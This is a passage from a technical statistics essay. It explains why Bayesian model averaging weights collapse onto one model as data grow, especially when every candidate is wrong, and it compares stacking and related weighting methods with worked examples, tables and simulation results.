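Using the full mixture corrects the shape of the interval, but it can't account for possibilities that none of the models includes. Dormann and colleagues compared methods for combining four equally weighted simple regressions in an example where they knew the true answer. They built 95% intervals from the models' variances and estimated correlations, from Buckland's formula, and from the mixture. All three methods produced intervals that contained the truth less than 95% of the time, which they took as a sign of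 bias in the models. A single regression containing all the variables had accurate coverage. This is only one example, and it used equal weights instead of posterior ones.

Concentrating the weight on one model narrows the mixture interval for the same reason that it shrinks the spread. When the set includes D, with a weight of 0.988 and a forecast of 104, the 90% interval runs from about 96 to 112, almost the same as D's interval alone. The mixture still has a peak around C's forecast of 130, but that peak holds less than a thousandth of the probability.

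## What theory proves about the weights as data accumulate

Model D received nearly all the weight because its log marginal likelihood was five units above A's. Gaps of that size are common in large samples, since the gap between two models generally widens as data accumulate. One model in a fixed candidate set therefore usually ends up with nearly all the weight, even if it is a poor one.

### Why the gap grows in proportion to the sample

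Because a log marginal likelihood is a sum of log scores, the log Bayes factor between two models is a sum of differences in log score, one for each observation. If model 1 predicts better than model 2 by an average of 0.01 log units per observation, the log Bayes factor in its favor will be about 1 after 100 observations and about 100 after 10,000.

That average difference depends on how far each model is from the process that made the data. Statisticians measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log probability per observation that a forecaster loses by using the model in place of the true process:

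$$\mathrm{KL}_k = E\big[\log g(x) - \log f_k(x \mid \theta_k^*)\big] ,$$

where $g$ is the true process, $f_k$ is model $k$, and $\theta_k^*$ is the parameter value that makes the loss smallest. The divergence is zero if the model can reproduce the true process exactly, and positive otherwise. In the difference between two models' divergences, the term with $g$ cancels.

For independent observations, the log Bayes factor of model 1 over model 2 is then roughly

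$$\log B_{12} \approx n\,(\mathrm{KL}_2 - \mathrm{KL}_1) \;+\; \sqrt{n}\, s\, Z \;+\; \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}\log n ,$$

plus a constant that depends on the priors. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in log score on a single observation, $Z$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of parameters. The first term is the trend, the second is luck in which data happened to arrive, and the third is the penalty for parameters that BIC also contains. With 10,000 observations, $n$ is 10,000, $\sqrt n$ is 100 and $\log n$ is 9.2. Any difference in divergence therefore dominates eventually, though a small one may take a very large sample.

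Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors*, prove that, under certain conditions, $\frac1n \log B_{12}$ converges to $\mathrm{KL}_2 - \mathrm{KL}_1$ for essentially every sequence of data the true process could produce. The result can hold even when every model is wrong and when the observations depend on one another, as in a time series. With dependent observations, the divergence is a long-run average per observation. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) describes the 2017 theorem as the most general result of its kind for Bayes factors. The theorem concerns only the limit and does not give a sample size at which an analyst can rely on it.

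### Ten times the data

Models A, B and C had log marginal likelihoods of −50, −50.5 and −52. If the analyst collects ten times as much data, and each observation carries the same evidence on average, these become −500, −505 and −520. Suppose the price forecasts also stay at 100, 110 and 130. The noise part of the variance stays at 20, and the part due to uncertain parameters falls from 5 to about 0.5.

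| | Original data | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of A, B and C | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 0.993, 0.007, about 0 |
| Averaged mean | 105.8 | 100.1 |
| Spread | 71 | 0.7 |
| Total variance | 96 | 21 |
| 90% interval | 93 to 128 | 93 to 108 |
| Effective number of models | 2.2 | 1.01 |

The effective number of models is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals 3 when three models have equal weights and 1 when one model has all the weight. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this number to detect when the weights collapse onto one model. The effective number does not depend on the models' predictions, so including near copies of a model raises it without adding any spread.

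The weights can collapse onto one model even with little data. Bhide and colleagues had a language model write up to 250 candidate models of US county losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires, and fitted each model to 20 counties. In all three tasks, BMA gave one model a weight of at least 0.998. Stacking the same candidates gave an effective number of models between 1.6 and 1.9.

The larger sample is strong evidence that A predicts this kind of data better than B does, by half a log unit for each batch the size of the original sample. But A's average log score per observation has not changed, so if A described the process badly before, it describes it just as badly now.

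The spread of 0.7 is still the correct expected squared error if one of the three models is true, but it doesn't have that meaning if none is. With ten times as much data, the spread falls to a hundredth of its original size, but if the price turns out to be 120, the squared error of the averaged forecast rises from 201 to 397 because the weight has moved from B and C to A.

### When the true process is one of the candidates

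A true model has a divergence of zero, and every model that cannot reproduce the process has a positive one. The theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues implies that the Bayes factor for the true model over any such rival grows exponentially with the amount of data. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the true model, which puts the chance of heads at 0.5, is compared with one that puts it at 0.6. The natural log of the Bayes factor for the true model grows by an average of 0.020 per toss. After 1,000 tosses it is typically about 20, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of several hundred million.

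This growth also reduces the influence of priors. The wider prior on one of A's coefficients cut A's weight to 0.12 with the original data. With ten times the data, it lowers the weight only from 0.993 to 0.94, and with a hundred times the data its effect is negligible. *Chernoff Index for Cox Test of Separate Parametric Families* (2016) shows, for two separate families of models, that the probability of the Bayes factor favouring the wrong one falls exponentially with sample size, at a rate that does not depend on the priors.

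The weights concentrate much more slowly when two models can both reproduce the process and one has more parameters than it needs. Both divergences are then zero, and only the logarithmic penalty separates the models. If exactly half of 10,000 tosses come up heads, the Bayes factor for the fair coin over the model that allows any chance of heads is only about 80. The delay has little effect on forecasts, because the flexible model's estimate of the chance of heads is by then very close to one half.

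When the true model is in the set, the spread of predictions should shrink towards zero, because the forecast error from not knowing the model shrinks too.

### When every candidate is wrong and one is nearest

The theorem requires only that one divergence be smaller than the other. If all the candidates are wrong, the weight goes to the one with the smallest divergence, however large that divergence is. For an infinite list of models, Chatterjee and colleagues also require that some model on the list attain the minimum.

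Suppose the coin is again fair, but the two models put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.95. On average, their log scores are worse than the true model's by 0.51 and 0.83 per toss, a difference of 0.32. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of the 0.9 model are more than 70 trillion to one. The averaged forecast is then a 90% chance of heads, and the spread is practically zero.

Two much better models, at 0.42 and 0.6, have divergences that differ by only 0.0074 log units per toss, so the weight concentrates about 43 times more slowly. The speed depends on the difference between the two models' divergences, which can be large even when both models are bad. An analyst who took fast concentration as a sign of a good model would trust the model at 0.9 more than the one at 0.42.

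The influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but the effect of a wrong model generally remains, according to the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore advises that automated research systems keep testing the preferred model directly, for instance by comparing data simulated from it with the real data.

Using one large model with a continuous parameter, as Gelman prefers, avoids the problem only if that model contains the truth. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* that the posterior distribution over a continuous parameter also narrows around the best-fitting value, even when that value describes the data poorly. They contrast this with how scientists treat a known failure of a model. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion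 rate for the universe that direct measurements contradict. More measurements of the same kind would narrow the model's posterior distribution, but they would not make cosmologists surer of any version of the model.

With a very large candidate set, the weight may not even go to the nearest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted ordinary regressions, which assume that the noise has the same size everywhere, to data in which its size varied. As the sample grew, the posterior weight moved to worse and worse models with more and more terms. They explain that when the model set is wrong, the data take longer to separate good candidates from bad ones, so each bad candidate has a larger chance of being ahead by luck. If there are enough bad candidates, one of them may always be ahead, though not always the same one.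 Their example of this permanent failure is a classification problem with infinitely many parameters, from earlier work by Grünwald and John Langford. With a finite list, whether of three models or 32,768, the weight does eventually go to the nearest model, but the sample needed may be larger than anyone has.

### When two models are equally wrong

If two wrong models have the same divergence, the trend is zero and chance determines which one the weights favor. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this case because biologists kept getting probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees that could not all be right. Their simplest example is a fair coin and two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The models are equally wrong, and more tosses give no information about which is better, yet the weights do not settle at one half each.

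If a fair coin is modelled as having a heads probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal prior weights, one model usually ends up with nearly all the weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log Bayes factor therefore moves up or down by 0.405 at every toss, which makes it a random walk. It has no tendency to return to zero, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses that distance is about 40, but a log Bayes factor of 2.9 in either direction already gives one model 95% of the weight. Neither model reaches 95% only if the number of heads lies between 4,997 and 5,003, which has a probability of 5.6%. One model therefore holds more than 95% of the weight in about 94% of data sets.

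| Tosses | Data sets in which one model holds over 95% | Data sets in which one model holds over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 99.1% |

In half of those data sets the favoured model gives heads a chance of 0.4, and in the other half 0.6. When each model has a weight of one half, the averaged chance of heads is 0.5, which is correct, and the spread is 0.01. Once one model has nearly all the weight, the averaged forecast is off by about 0.1, a squared error of about 0.01, and the spread is close to zero. In this example, the spread therefore shrinks as the error of the averaged forecast grows.

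Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove more generally that, for two equally wrong models whose best versions differ, the weight of either one tends to 0 or 1, each with probability one half. Hong and Preston (2012), in *Bayesian Averaging, Prediction and Nonnested Model Selection*, find that posterior odds reliably favor the best model with the fewest parameters when one model is a special case of the other, but not otherwise. This is because, in the expansion above, chance variation of order $\sqrt n$ outweighs the penalty of order $\log n$ when the models aren't nested.

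Two equally wrong models can be harmless if their best versions are the same. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, measurements come from a balance with no bias, while one model assumes a negative bias and the other a positive one. The weights vary almost at random from one large data set to the next, and they are usually near 0 or 1 if the models assume too little measurement noise. But each model estimates a bias very close to zero, so it hardly matters which one gets more weight.

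The spread can also fail to reflect disagreement between models about something other than the mean. Yang and Zhu compare two normal distributions with unknown means, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other of about 0.62, on data with a standard deviation of 1. The two models are equally wrong, and in large samples nearly all the weight goes to one of them by chance. Both estimate the mean correctly, so the spread stays close to zero. Yet a 90% interval from the narrow distribution contains only about 69% of future observations, while one from the wide distribution contains 99.9%.

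Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave much the same until the sample is large. Suppose two models for a fair coin put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The model at 0.42 is nearer the truth, and after 1,000 tosses it leads by an average of 7.4 log units, but the standard deviation of that lead is 11.5. In 14.8% of data sets, the worse model has more than 99% of the weight. The average lead doesn't reach one standard deviation until about 2,400 tosses. Yang and Zhu calculate that the worse model gets more than 99% of the weight in over 1% of data sets anywhere between 36 and 11,611 tosses, so a weight of 99% in that range is weaker evidence than it appears to be. The problem arises only when the models err in opposite directions. With 0.4 and 0.42, which are both too low, the better model takes over without this trouble.

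Evolutionary trees are a practical case. A tree shows the order in which species split from one another, and biologists estimate it from aligned DNA sequences with a model of how DNA changes. That model is always a simplification, so the competing combinations of tree and model are all wrong. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that all split at once, with some sites changing faster than others, and analysed it with a model that ignored the differences in speed. The three possible trees with only two-way splits were then equally wrong, but with long sequences one of them got almost all the weight, and which one depended on chance.

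They then simulated data from a binary tree with a very short inner branch, so that the true tree was slightly less wrong than its rivals. Theory guarantees that the true tree's weight eventually approaches 1, but confident errors became more common as the number of sites rose from 1,000 to 10,000. A wrong tree had more than 99% of the weight in 3.8% of data sets at 1,000 sites and in 16.6% at 10,000. At 10,000 sites, the true tree had less than 1% of the weight in 25% of data sets.

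Yang and Zhu leave open whether this is a fault of the method. One could blame the user for leaving the true model out of the set. If the analyst adds a model with the chance of heads at 0.5, it gains 0.020 log units per toss on each of the others and soon gets nearly all the weight. For trees, the equivalent is to give some prior probability to all species splitting at once, which may make no biological sense. They add that such remedies make the results extremely sensitive to the prior.

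Other remedies change how the weights respond to data. Huggins and Miller resample the data set, typically about 100 times, compute the posterior weights on each copy, and average them. In an exact tie, the averaged weights do tend to one half, provided each copy is much smaller than the original data set but not too small. For a near tie where the trend is twice the standard deviation of the random variation, their theory shows that ordinary weights go almost entirely to the worse model in about one data set in 50, while the resampled weight of the better model falls below 10% in fewer than 7 data sets in 100,000.

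Ordinary Bayesian updating weights each candidate according to its own log score. McLatchie and colleagues instead favour weights that improve the log score of the combined forecast. With enough tosses, their version would split the weight evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, because only that mixture gives a 50% chance of heads. For 0.42 and 0.6 it would settle at about 0.56 and 0.44. In both cases the spread remains however much data arrives, a sign that no single candidate is adequate. For 0.9 and 0.95 the spread would disappear and all the weight would still go to 0.9, because no mixture of the two gets closer to 0.5 than 0.9 does. A bias that all the candidates share goes undetected with this method, as it does with BMA.

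### Three causes of overconfidence

A weight near one is overconfident when a different sample from the same process could easily have given it to another model. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found this in published work in economics and brain imaging, and worked out for regression models what makes it likely. They take two regressions that may both be wrong, assume that both use the same known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and Zellner's g-prior, and ask how much the log Bayes factor would vary if the same process produced new data again and again. Its variance is

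$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} \;+\; \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2} \lVert H_1 - H_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

In the formula, $\sigma_*^2$ is the true noise variance, and $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the fitted values that models 1 and 2 would give if the data had no noise. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the matrices that turn observations into fitted values, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The average log Bayes factor depends on the difference between the two divergences and on the number of predictors in each model, as in the general theory.

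**Models that approximate the truth in very different ways.** The term $\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared gaps between the two models' fitted values. The further apart the fitted values are, the more strongly noise in an observation can favour one model over the other. If they differ by half a standard deviation of the noise on each of 100 observations, the term equals 25, and noise gives the log Bayes factor a standard deviation of 5. If the models also have the same number of predictors and are equally far from the truth, the average log Bayes factor is zero, and in about a third of data sets one model gets more than 99.3% of the weight. With four times as many observations the standard deviation is 10, because the log Bayes factor is again a random walk.

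Every predictor lets a model fit some of the noise. If two models share a predictor, this effect cancels, but if their predictors differ, one model may fit the noise in this particular sample better than the other. Oelrich and colleagues prove that $\lVert H_1 - H_2\rVert_F^2$ counts the degrees of freedom that the two models do not share, shrunk slightly by the prior. Two regressions with 10 predictors each, all unrelated, have 20 unshared degrees of freedom between them, which adds about 10 to the variance. If they share nine predictors and differ in one, they have 2, which adds about 1. Comparing many overlapping regressions, as in variable selection, is therefore safer than comparing a few large models built on different principles.

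Both terms grow with $\sigma_*^2/\sigma^2$, the ratio of the real noise variance to the variance the models assume. If the real variance is twice the assumed one, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. When two models both assume too little noise, ordinary errors count as strong evidence between them and move the weights a long way. Yang and Zhu's balance shows the same effect.

The formula assumes normal errors and a known variance. Oelrich and colleagues extend it to a common unknown variance and to several outcomes at once. In their numerical experiments, the same three factors also matter when the variances are unknown and different. A large variance in the gap between models does not by itself make a weight overconfident, because the average gap may be many times larger than chance alone can produce if one model is much closer to the truth.

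Their result complicates the usual advice on building a candidate set. Draper recommends widely different models, to capture the full range of structural uncertainty, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want candidates that the data can distinguish. Oelrich and colleagues agree that a wide range is good if the analyst can include many intermediate models. With only a few models far apart, which is the common situation, the weights depend most on chance variation in the sample. When chance puts nearly all the weight on one model, the spread no longer shows the disagreement for which the analyst chose the models.

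The variance formula does not include the two models' distance from the truth. That distance only limits how far apart the models can be, since two models equally far from the truth can be at most twice that distance from each other. Badly wrong models can therefore disagree more than accurate ones, but they may also agree closely.

### Zero spread with any size of error

Because the weights depend only on differences between the candidates' divergences, the spread measures how well the data separate the candidates from one another, which is a different thing from how far any of them is from the truth. For a fair coin and a very long run of tosses, BMA gives these results:

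| Chance of heads in the two models | Model that gets the weight | Spread | Squared error of the averaged chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 and 0.6 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | either, by luck | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.16 |

The tosses reveal the difference between these cases. If the chance of heads were 0.9, the model at 0.9 would average a log score of about −0.33 per toss. On a fair coin it averages about −1.20, and the shortfall is obvious within a few dozen tosses. The weights do not reflect the shortfall, because the model at 0.95 scored even worse.

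## Simulations in which the true process is known

In the coin examples, we can calculate the error exactly because the true chance of heads is given. The true process is also known in a simulation, even when the models are too complicated to work out on paper. The experimenter chooses a process, draws data from it, applies BMA and its rivals to the data, and compares their forecasts with the process. Repeating this hundreds of times gives each method's average error and its coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside its intervals at a stated level such as 90%. But the ranking of the methods depends heavily on how wrong the experimenter makes the candidate models and in what way, and a simulation cannot show whether a real problem resembles that setup.

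### Soft selection and the three circles

In 2000 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos compared several ways of combining classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, on public benchmark problems. Bayesian model averaging had the highest error rate, and Domingos suggested that it might be flawed.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the result was unsurprising. BMA gives the probability of each label for the next case, assuming that exactly one of the candidates produced all the data. The weights express only uncertainty about which candidate that was. Minka calls this "soft model selection", because BMA puts nearly all the weight on one candidate once there are enough data to tell them apart.

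Minka's example has points on a plane and three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class o if it lies inside at least two circles, and to class x otherwise. Each candidate classifier is a single circle that labels everything inside it o and everything outside it x. At every point at least two circles give the right label, so an equal vote of the three is never wrong. The circles are not quite symmetrical, and the top one fits the data slightly better than the other two. As training points are added, BMA shifts its weight to the top circle and becomes less accurate on a fixed test set.

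The spread also becomes misleading. With equal weights, the spread is 2/9 wherever one circle disagrees with the other two, and the majority vote is right at all of those points. Once the top circle has all the weight, the spread is zero everywhere, even where the other two circles disagree with it and are right.

Minka adds that the second classifier eventually gets all the weight even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, though this can take a very long time. Suppose the two never err on the same case, as in the circles, and the analyst assumes a 20% error rate for both. Each case that only one of them gets right multiplies the odds between them by four. The better classifier's average lead takes about 40 million cases to reach one standard deviation of the chance variation. After 1,000 cases, one of the two has more than 95% of the weight in about nine data sets out of ten, and it is the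 worse one nearly half the time.

Minka's remedy still uses Bayes's theorem, but each candidate is now a weighted vote of the classifiers, and the average is taken over these votes. On the circles, this converges to the equal vote. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues tested the remedy in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (2011) on 50 public data sets, including the 26 that Domingos had used. They trained ten decision trees per data set and gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3. This makes 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible votes, each with the same prior probability.

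| Method | Mean accuracy on 50 data sets |
|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging over weighted votes | 83.9% |
| Boosting (later trees concentrate on cases that earlier ones got wrong) | 83.6% |
| Bagging (equal vote of trees trained on resampled data) | 82.8% |
| A single tree | 82.4% |
| BMA over the ten trees | 81.6% |

The averaged votes had a statistically significant lead over BMA and the single tree, but not over boosting. Two data sets account for nearly all of BMA's deficit against the single tree. On one of them, about yeast proteins, BMA scored 31% and the single tree 56%. BMA should have scored about as well as a single tree even if it had put all its weight on one, so concentration of weight alone cannot explain the 31%. Without those two data sets, BMA and the single tree both average about 83.5%, as they should if BMA acts as a soft selection of one tree. The averaged votes are still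 about 1.5 points ahead.

The true process is still unknown in these benchmarks. Minka objects that benchmarks measure how well a method performs when its assumptions are wrong, rather than when they hold.

### Moving the truth away from the candidates

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, varied the mismatch. The three candidate regressions have no predictors in common. One uses $X_1$ to $X_3$, another $X_4$ to $X_6$, and the last $X_7$ to $X_9$. Clarke generated 100 observations from each of four true processes, with every coefficient equal to 1 and a noise variance of 1. The table gives the expected squared error of the averaged coefficients.

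| Predictors in the true process | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_4, X_7$ | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_4, X_{10}$ | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_{10}, X_{11}$ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA predicts best when the true model is among the candidates. In the other rows its error barely changes, because the nearest candidate, the regression on $X_1$ to $X_3$, is equally far from the truth each time: it omits two of the true predictors and includes one irrelevant one. Stacking does better than BMA when the true model includes predictors from more than one candidate, since a combination can then come closer to the truth than any single regression. When no candidate contains either of the two missing predictors, combining the candidates doesn't help, and stacking does slightly worse than BMA.

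Clarke ran larger experiments with polynomials and other functions. BMA tended to win when the part of the true process missing from the candidate models was small or resembled one of them, and stacking tended to win when it was large or changed faster than any candidate could. When the candidates covered every subset of the predictors, BMA won if they could accommodate the missing term, and otherwise stacking seemed better. This seems to conflict with the last row of the table. Clarke concedes that there is no general way to identify the directions in which BMA fails, so a forecaster can't tell from the candidates which method to trust.

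### How stacking sets its weights

David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992 as a way to combine point forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, extended it to whole predictive distributions. For each observation $y_i$ and each model $M_k$, the analyst computes $p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$, the probability the model gives to $y_i$ after learning from all the other observations. With $n$ observations and $K$ models this makes a table of $n \times K$ numbers. The weights are those that solve

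$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{k=1}^K w_k = 1 .$$

The quantity being maximized is the average log score of the combined forecast on observations withheld from the models. The constraint keeps the combination a proper probability distribution, because negative weights could give some outcomes a negative probability. The analyst then fits each model to all the data and averages the predictive distributions with these weights.

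Pseudo-BMA uses the same table but scores each model separately:

$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)\Big) .$$

Pseudo-BMA weights concentrate as posterior weights do, so Yao and colleagues also propose pseudo-BMA+. It gives the observations random weights that add up to one, recomputes the pseudo-BMA weights, and averages the results over many repetitions. The variation between repetitions reflects the possibility that another sample would have favoured another model.

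A small example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a narrow model gives a probability density of 0.3 to nine observations out of ten and 0.001 to the tenth, an outlier. A broad model gives 0.2 to all ten.

| Weight of the narrow model | 10 observations | 100 observations, same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-BMA | 0.16 | 0.0000001 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | about 0.47 | about 0.17 |
| Stacking | 0.70 | 0.70 |

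The average log score is −1.77 for the narrow model, −1.61 for the broad one and −1.46 for the stacked combination. Pseudo-BMA drops the narrow model because it predicts one observation in ten badly, although it predicts the other nine better than the broad model does. Stacking keeps the narrow model because a weight of 0.30 on the broad model is enough to account for the outlier.

Computing the table exactly would mean refitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight the simulated parameter values to approximate the fit without $y_i$. A few large weights can dominate the result, so they smooth the largest weights and use a diagnostic to flag observations for which the analyst should refit the model. They found the approximation poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

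### Eight bell curves and fifteen regressions

In the simplest simulation by Yao and colleagues, the data come from a bell curve with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The candidates are eight bell curves with the same standard deviation and means 1, 2, and so on up to 8, so the truth is outside the set. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had a higher log score than BMA except in extremely small samples, and a smaller squared error. For very large samples, a direct calculation gives the size of the differences:

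| | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the curves at 3 and 4 | 1 and 0 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Averaged mean | 3.00 | 3.38 |
| Squared error of the averaged mean | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Spread | 0 | 0.24 |
| Log score lost per observation | 0.080 | 0.011 |
| Coverage of a 90% interval | 87% | 93% |

Neither spread equals the squared error. The spread is zero for BMA, whose squared error is 0.16, and 0.24 for stacking, whose squared error is almost zero. The argument that the spread equals the expected squared error is valid only if each weight is the probability that its model is true. Stacking weights are instead chosen to make the mixture resemble the data, which here requires combining two curves on either side of the truth.

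Yao and colleagues also fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the curve at 4. BMA's log score worsened as the number of copies grew, while stacking's was essentially unchanged, because copies add no new combinations of curves.

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues compared seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, with 100 repetitions. All 15 predictors affected the outcome and together explained four-fifths of its variance. When each candidate regression contained a single predictor, stacking had the best log score, even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+ beat plain pseudo-BMA, which did about as well as BMA. BMA was always better than choosing one model, but the advantage disappeared as BMA's weight became concentrated on a single regression.

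They then let the $k$-th candidate contain the first $k$ predictors, so that the largest candidate is the true model. BMA should be at its best here, but in large samples it did much worse than stacking and the other methods based on leave-one-out forecasts, nearly all of which put all their weight on the true regression. Yao and colleagues blame the wide prior on the coefficients. Their recipe makes the fifteenth coefficient about 0.11. With 200 observations, including that predictor improves the log likelihood by only about 2, while a prior with a standard deviation of 10 lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 5, so BMA tends to leave out a predictor that is in the true model. BMA is optimal on average over problems drawn from its own priors, but this prior would very rarely produce 15 small coefficients.

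Stacking does not always predict much better than other weighting methods. Dormann and colleagues simulated 70 observations with four predictors, generated the outcome somewhat differently in two groups so that several models had similar support, and combined all 16 possible regressions in 19 ways. They measured the typical size of the prediction error on 70 new observations and repeated the simulation 100 times. The median error was 1.074 with BIC weights, 1.079 with stacking and 1.110 with equal weights. The best single regression, which a forecaster would not have known in advance, reached 1.076. Most weighting methods were no better than several of the individual regressions. Estimating the weights adds error, which can cancel the gain from using better weights.

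### Objections to stacking

In a comment published with the paper by Yao and colleagues, Merlise Clyde changed the bell-curve example so that the true mean is 42. BMA puts all its weight on the curve at 8, and stacking can do no better. The forecast is 34 too low with either method, and the spread is zero.

Clyde also pointed out that the sum-to-one constraint can prevent stacking from reaching the truth when the truth is a sum of the candidates' contributions. Suppose 15 uncorrelated predictors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, all have a coefficient of 1, and each candidate regression contains one of them. Stacking for squared error gives every regression a weight of 1/15, which shrinks each coefficient to a fifteenth of its true value. The squared error falls only from 14 for a single regression to about 13. Giving every regression a weight of 1 would be correct, but the constraint forbids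 this, and it cannot simply be dropped when stacking whole distributions. Stacking's best log score in the experiment with single-predictor regressions is therefore weak evidence that it came close to the truth. Yao and colleagues agreed that stacking can do no better than the best weighted average of the candidates.

Robert Winkler and three co-authors proposed averaging percentiles instead of probabilities. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the curves at 3 and 4, this recovers the true curve exactly. They cite Stephen Hora's result that an average of well-calibrated probability distributions cannot be well calibrated unless the distributions are identical. The average is typically too wide, like the stacked interval above, which had 93% coverage.

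Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide argued that the log score itself can mislead. They reused the setting in which Grünwald and van Ommen had shown BMA moving to ever larger regressions. A coin toss decides how each data point arises. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the outcome is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The candidates are polynomials of degree up to 30, and all assume equal noise everywhere. The right curve is flat at zero, so even the simplest candidate contains it. With 50 observations, BMA produced a badly wrong curve, and stacking produced a milder version of the same error. The method Grünwald and de Heide prefer weakens the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power below one. Stacking caught up with it at about 80 observations and BMA at about 120.

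Grünwald and de Heide's explanation is that a complicated polynomial model averages over many bad curves, and the mixture can still resemble the uneven noise better than any single curve does. The mixture then gets a good log score even though its mean is a poor forecast. A forecaster judged by squared error would do better with the simplest candidate. Grünwald and de Heide acknowledge that the stacking software gave unstable results in many runs, and that keeping only the runs that passed its diagnostic may have biased the comparison. They found the same overfitting when they used leave-one-out scores to choose a single model.

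Yao and colleagues accept in their rejoinder that the weights can maximise whatever score the user cares about, not only the log score. They want to try a score for intervals. If there are very many candidate models, they prefer a single larger model, as Gelman did in 2011.

Haakon Bakka and colleagues raised the problem of noise in the weights. In a study of fish larvae, they had compared six models by leave-one-out log score, and a few observations largely decided the ranking. After resampling the score differences, they could tell that the model without a spatial component was worse, but could not rank the other five. Stacking would still give those five definite weights, which Bakka and colleagues consider highly arbitrary.

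Leave-one-out scoring also treats observations as interchangeable, which does not suit time series such as prices or weather. For these, Philip Dawid and Marco Ferreira suggested scoring each model on how well it forecasts the next observation from the earlier ones. Yao and colleagues agreed, and added that the weights could change over time, with a penalty on abrupt changes. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman later worked with Gregor Pirš on hierarchical stacking, which lets the weights depend on the inputs and pulls them towards common values where data are scarce. Flexible weights can overfit. In the 16-regression simulation by Dormann and colleagues, two methods that used a further model to combine the forecasts had larger errors (1.135 and 1.181) than equal weights.

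### Coverage of intervals around an average

Most of these simulations measure the forecast's error or log score. Dormann and colleagues also compared three ways of building a 95% interval. In their one example, with four equally weighted regressions, all three covered the truth too rarely, and the narrowest intervals did worst.

| Method | What it assumes | Coverage of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation with correlations estimated by resampling | The average is unbiased | Lowest |
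| Buckland's formula | The average is unbiased and the models' predictions are perfectly correlated | Higher, still below 95% |
| Mixture of the models' distributions | Each model may be the true one | Highest of the three, still below 95% |
| One regression containing all the predictors | That regression includes the truth | Accurate |

BMA reports the interval from the mixture of the models' predictions. With equal weights, every model's disagreement widens that interval in full. Concentrated posterior weights would have made it even narrower.

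Some earlier simulations found that averaging improves coverage, but Dormann and colleagues note that those studies left the full regression out of the candidate set. When Paul Kabaila and colleagues re-analysed one of the averaging methods in 2015, the full regression still had better coverage. Its forecasts are less stable, however. In the 16-regression simulation, its typical error was 1.086, slightly more than with BIC weights or stacking. There is also no full regression to use when the candidates are not special cases of one larger model. In that case, Dormann and colleagues see no alternative to averaging if the forecaster wants the interval to reflect the choice of model.

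William Weimin Yoo asked in the discussion of stacking whether its intervals would be wider or narrower than those of the single models. In the bell-curve example they are wider, because the stacked mixture has a variance of 1.24, while each single curve has a variance of 1.

### What a stacking weight stands for

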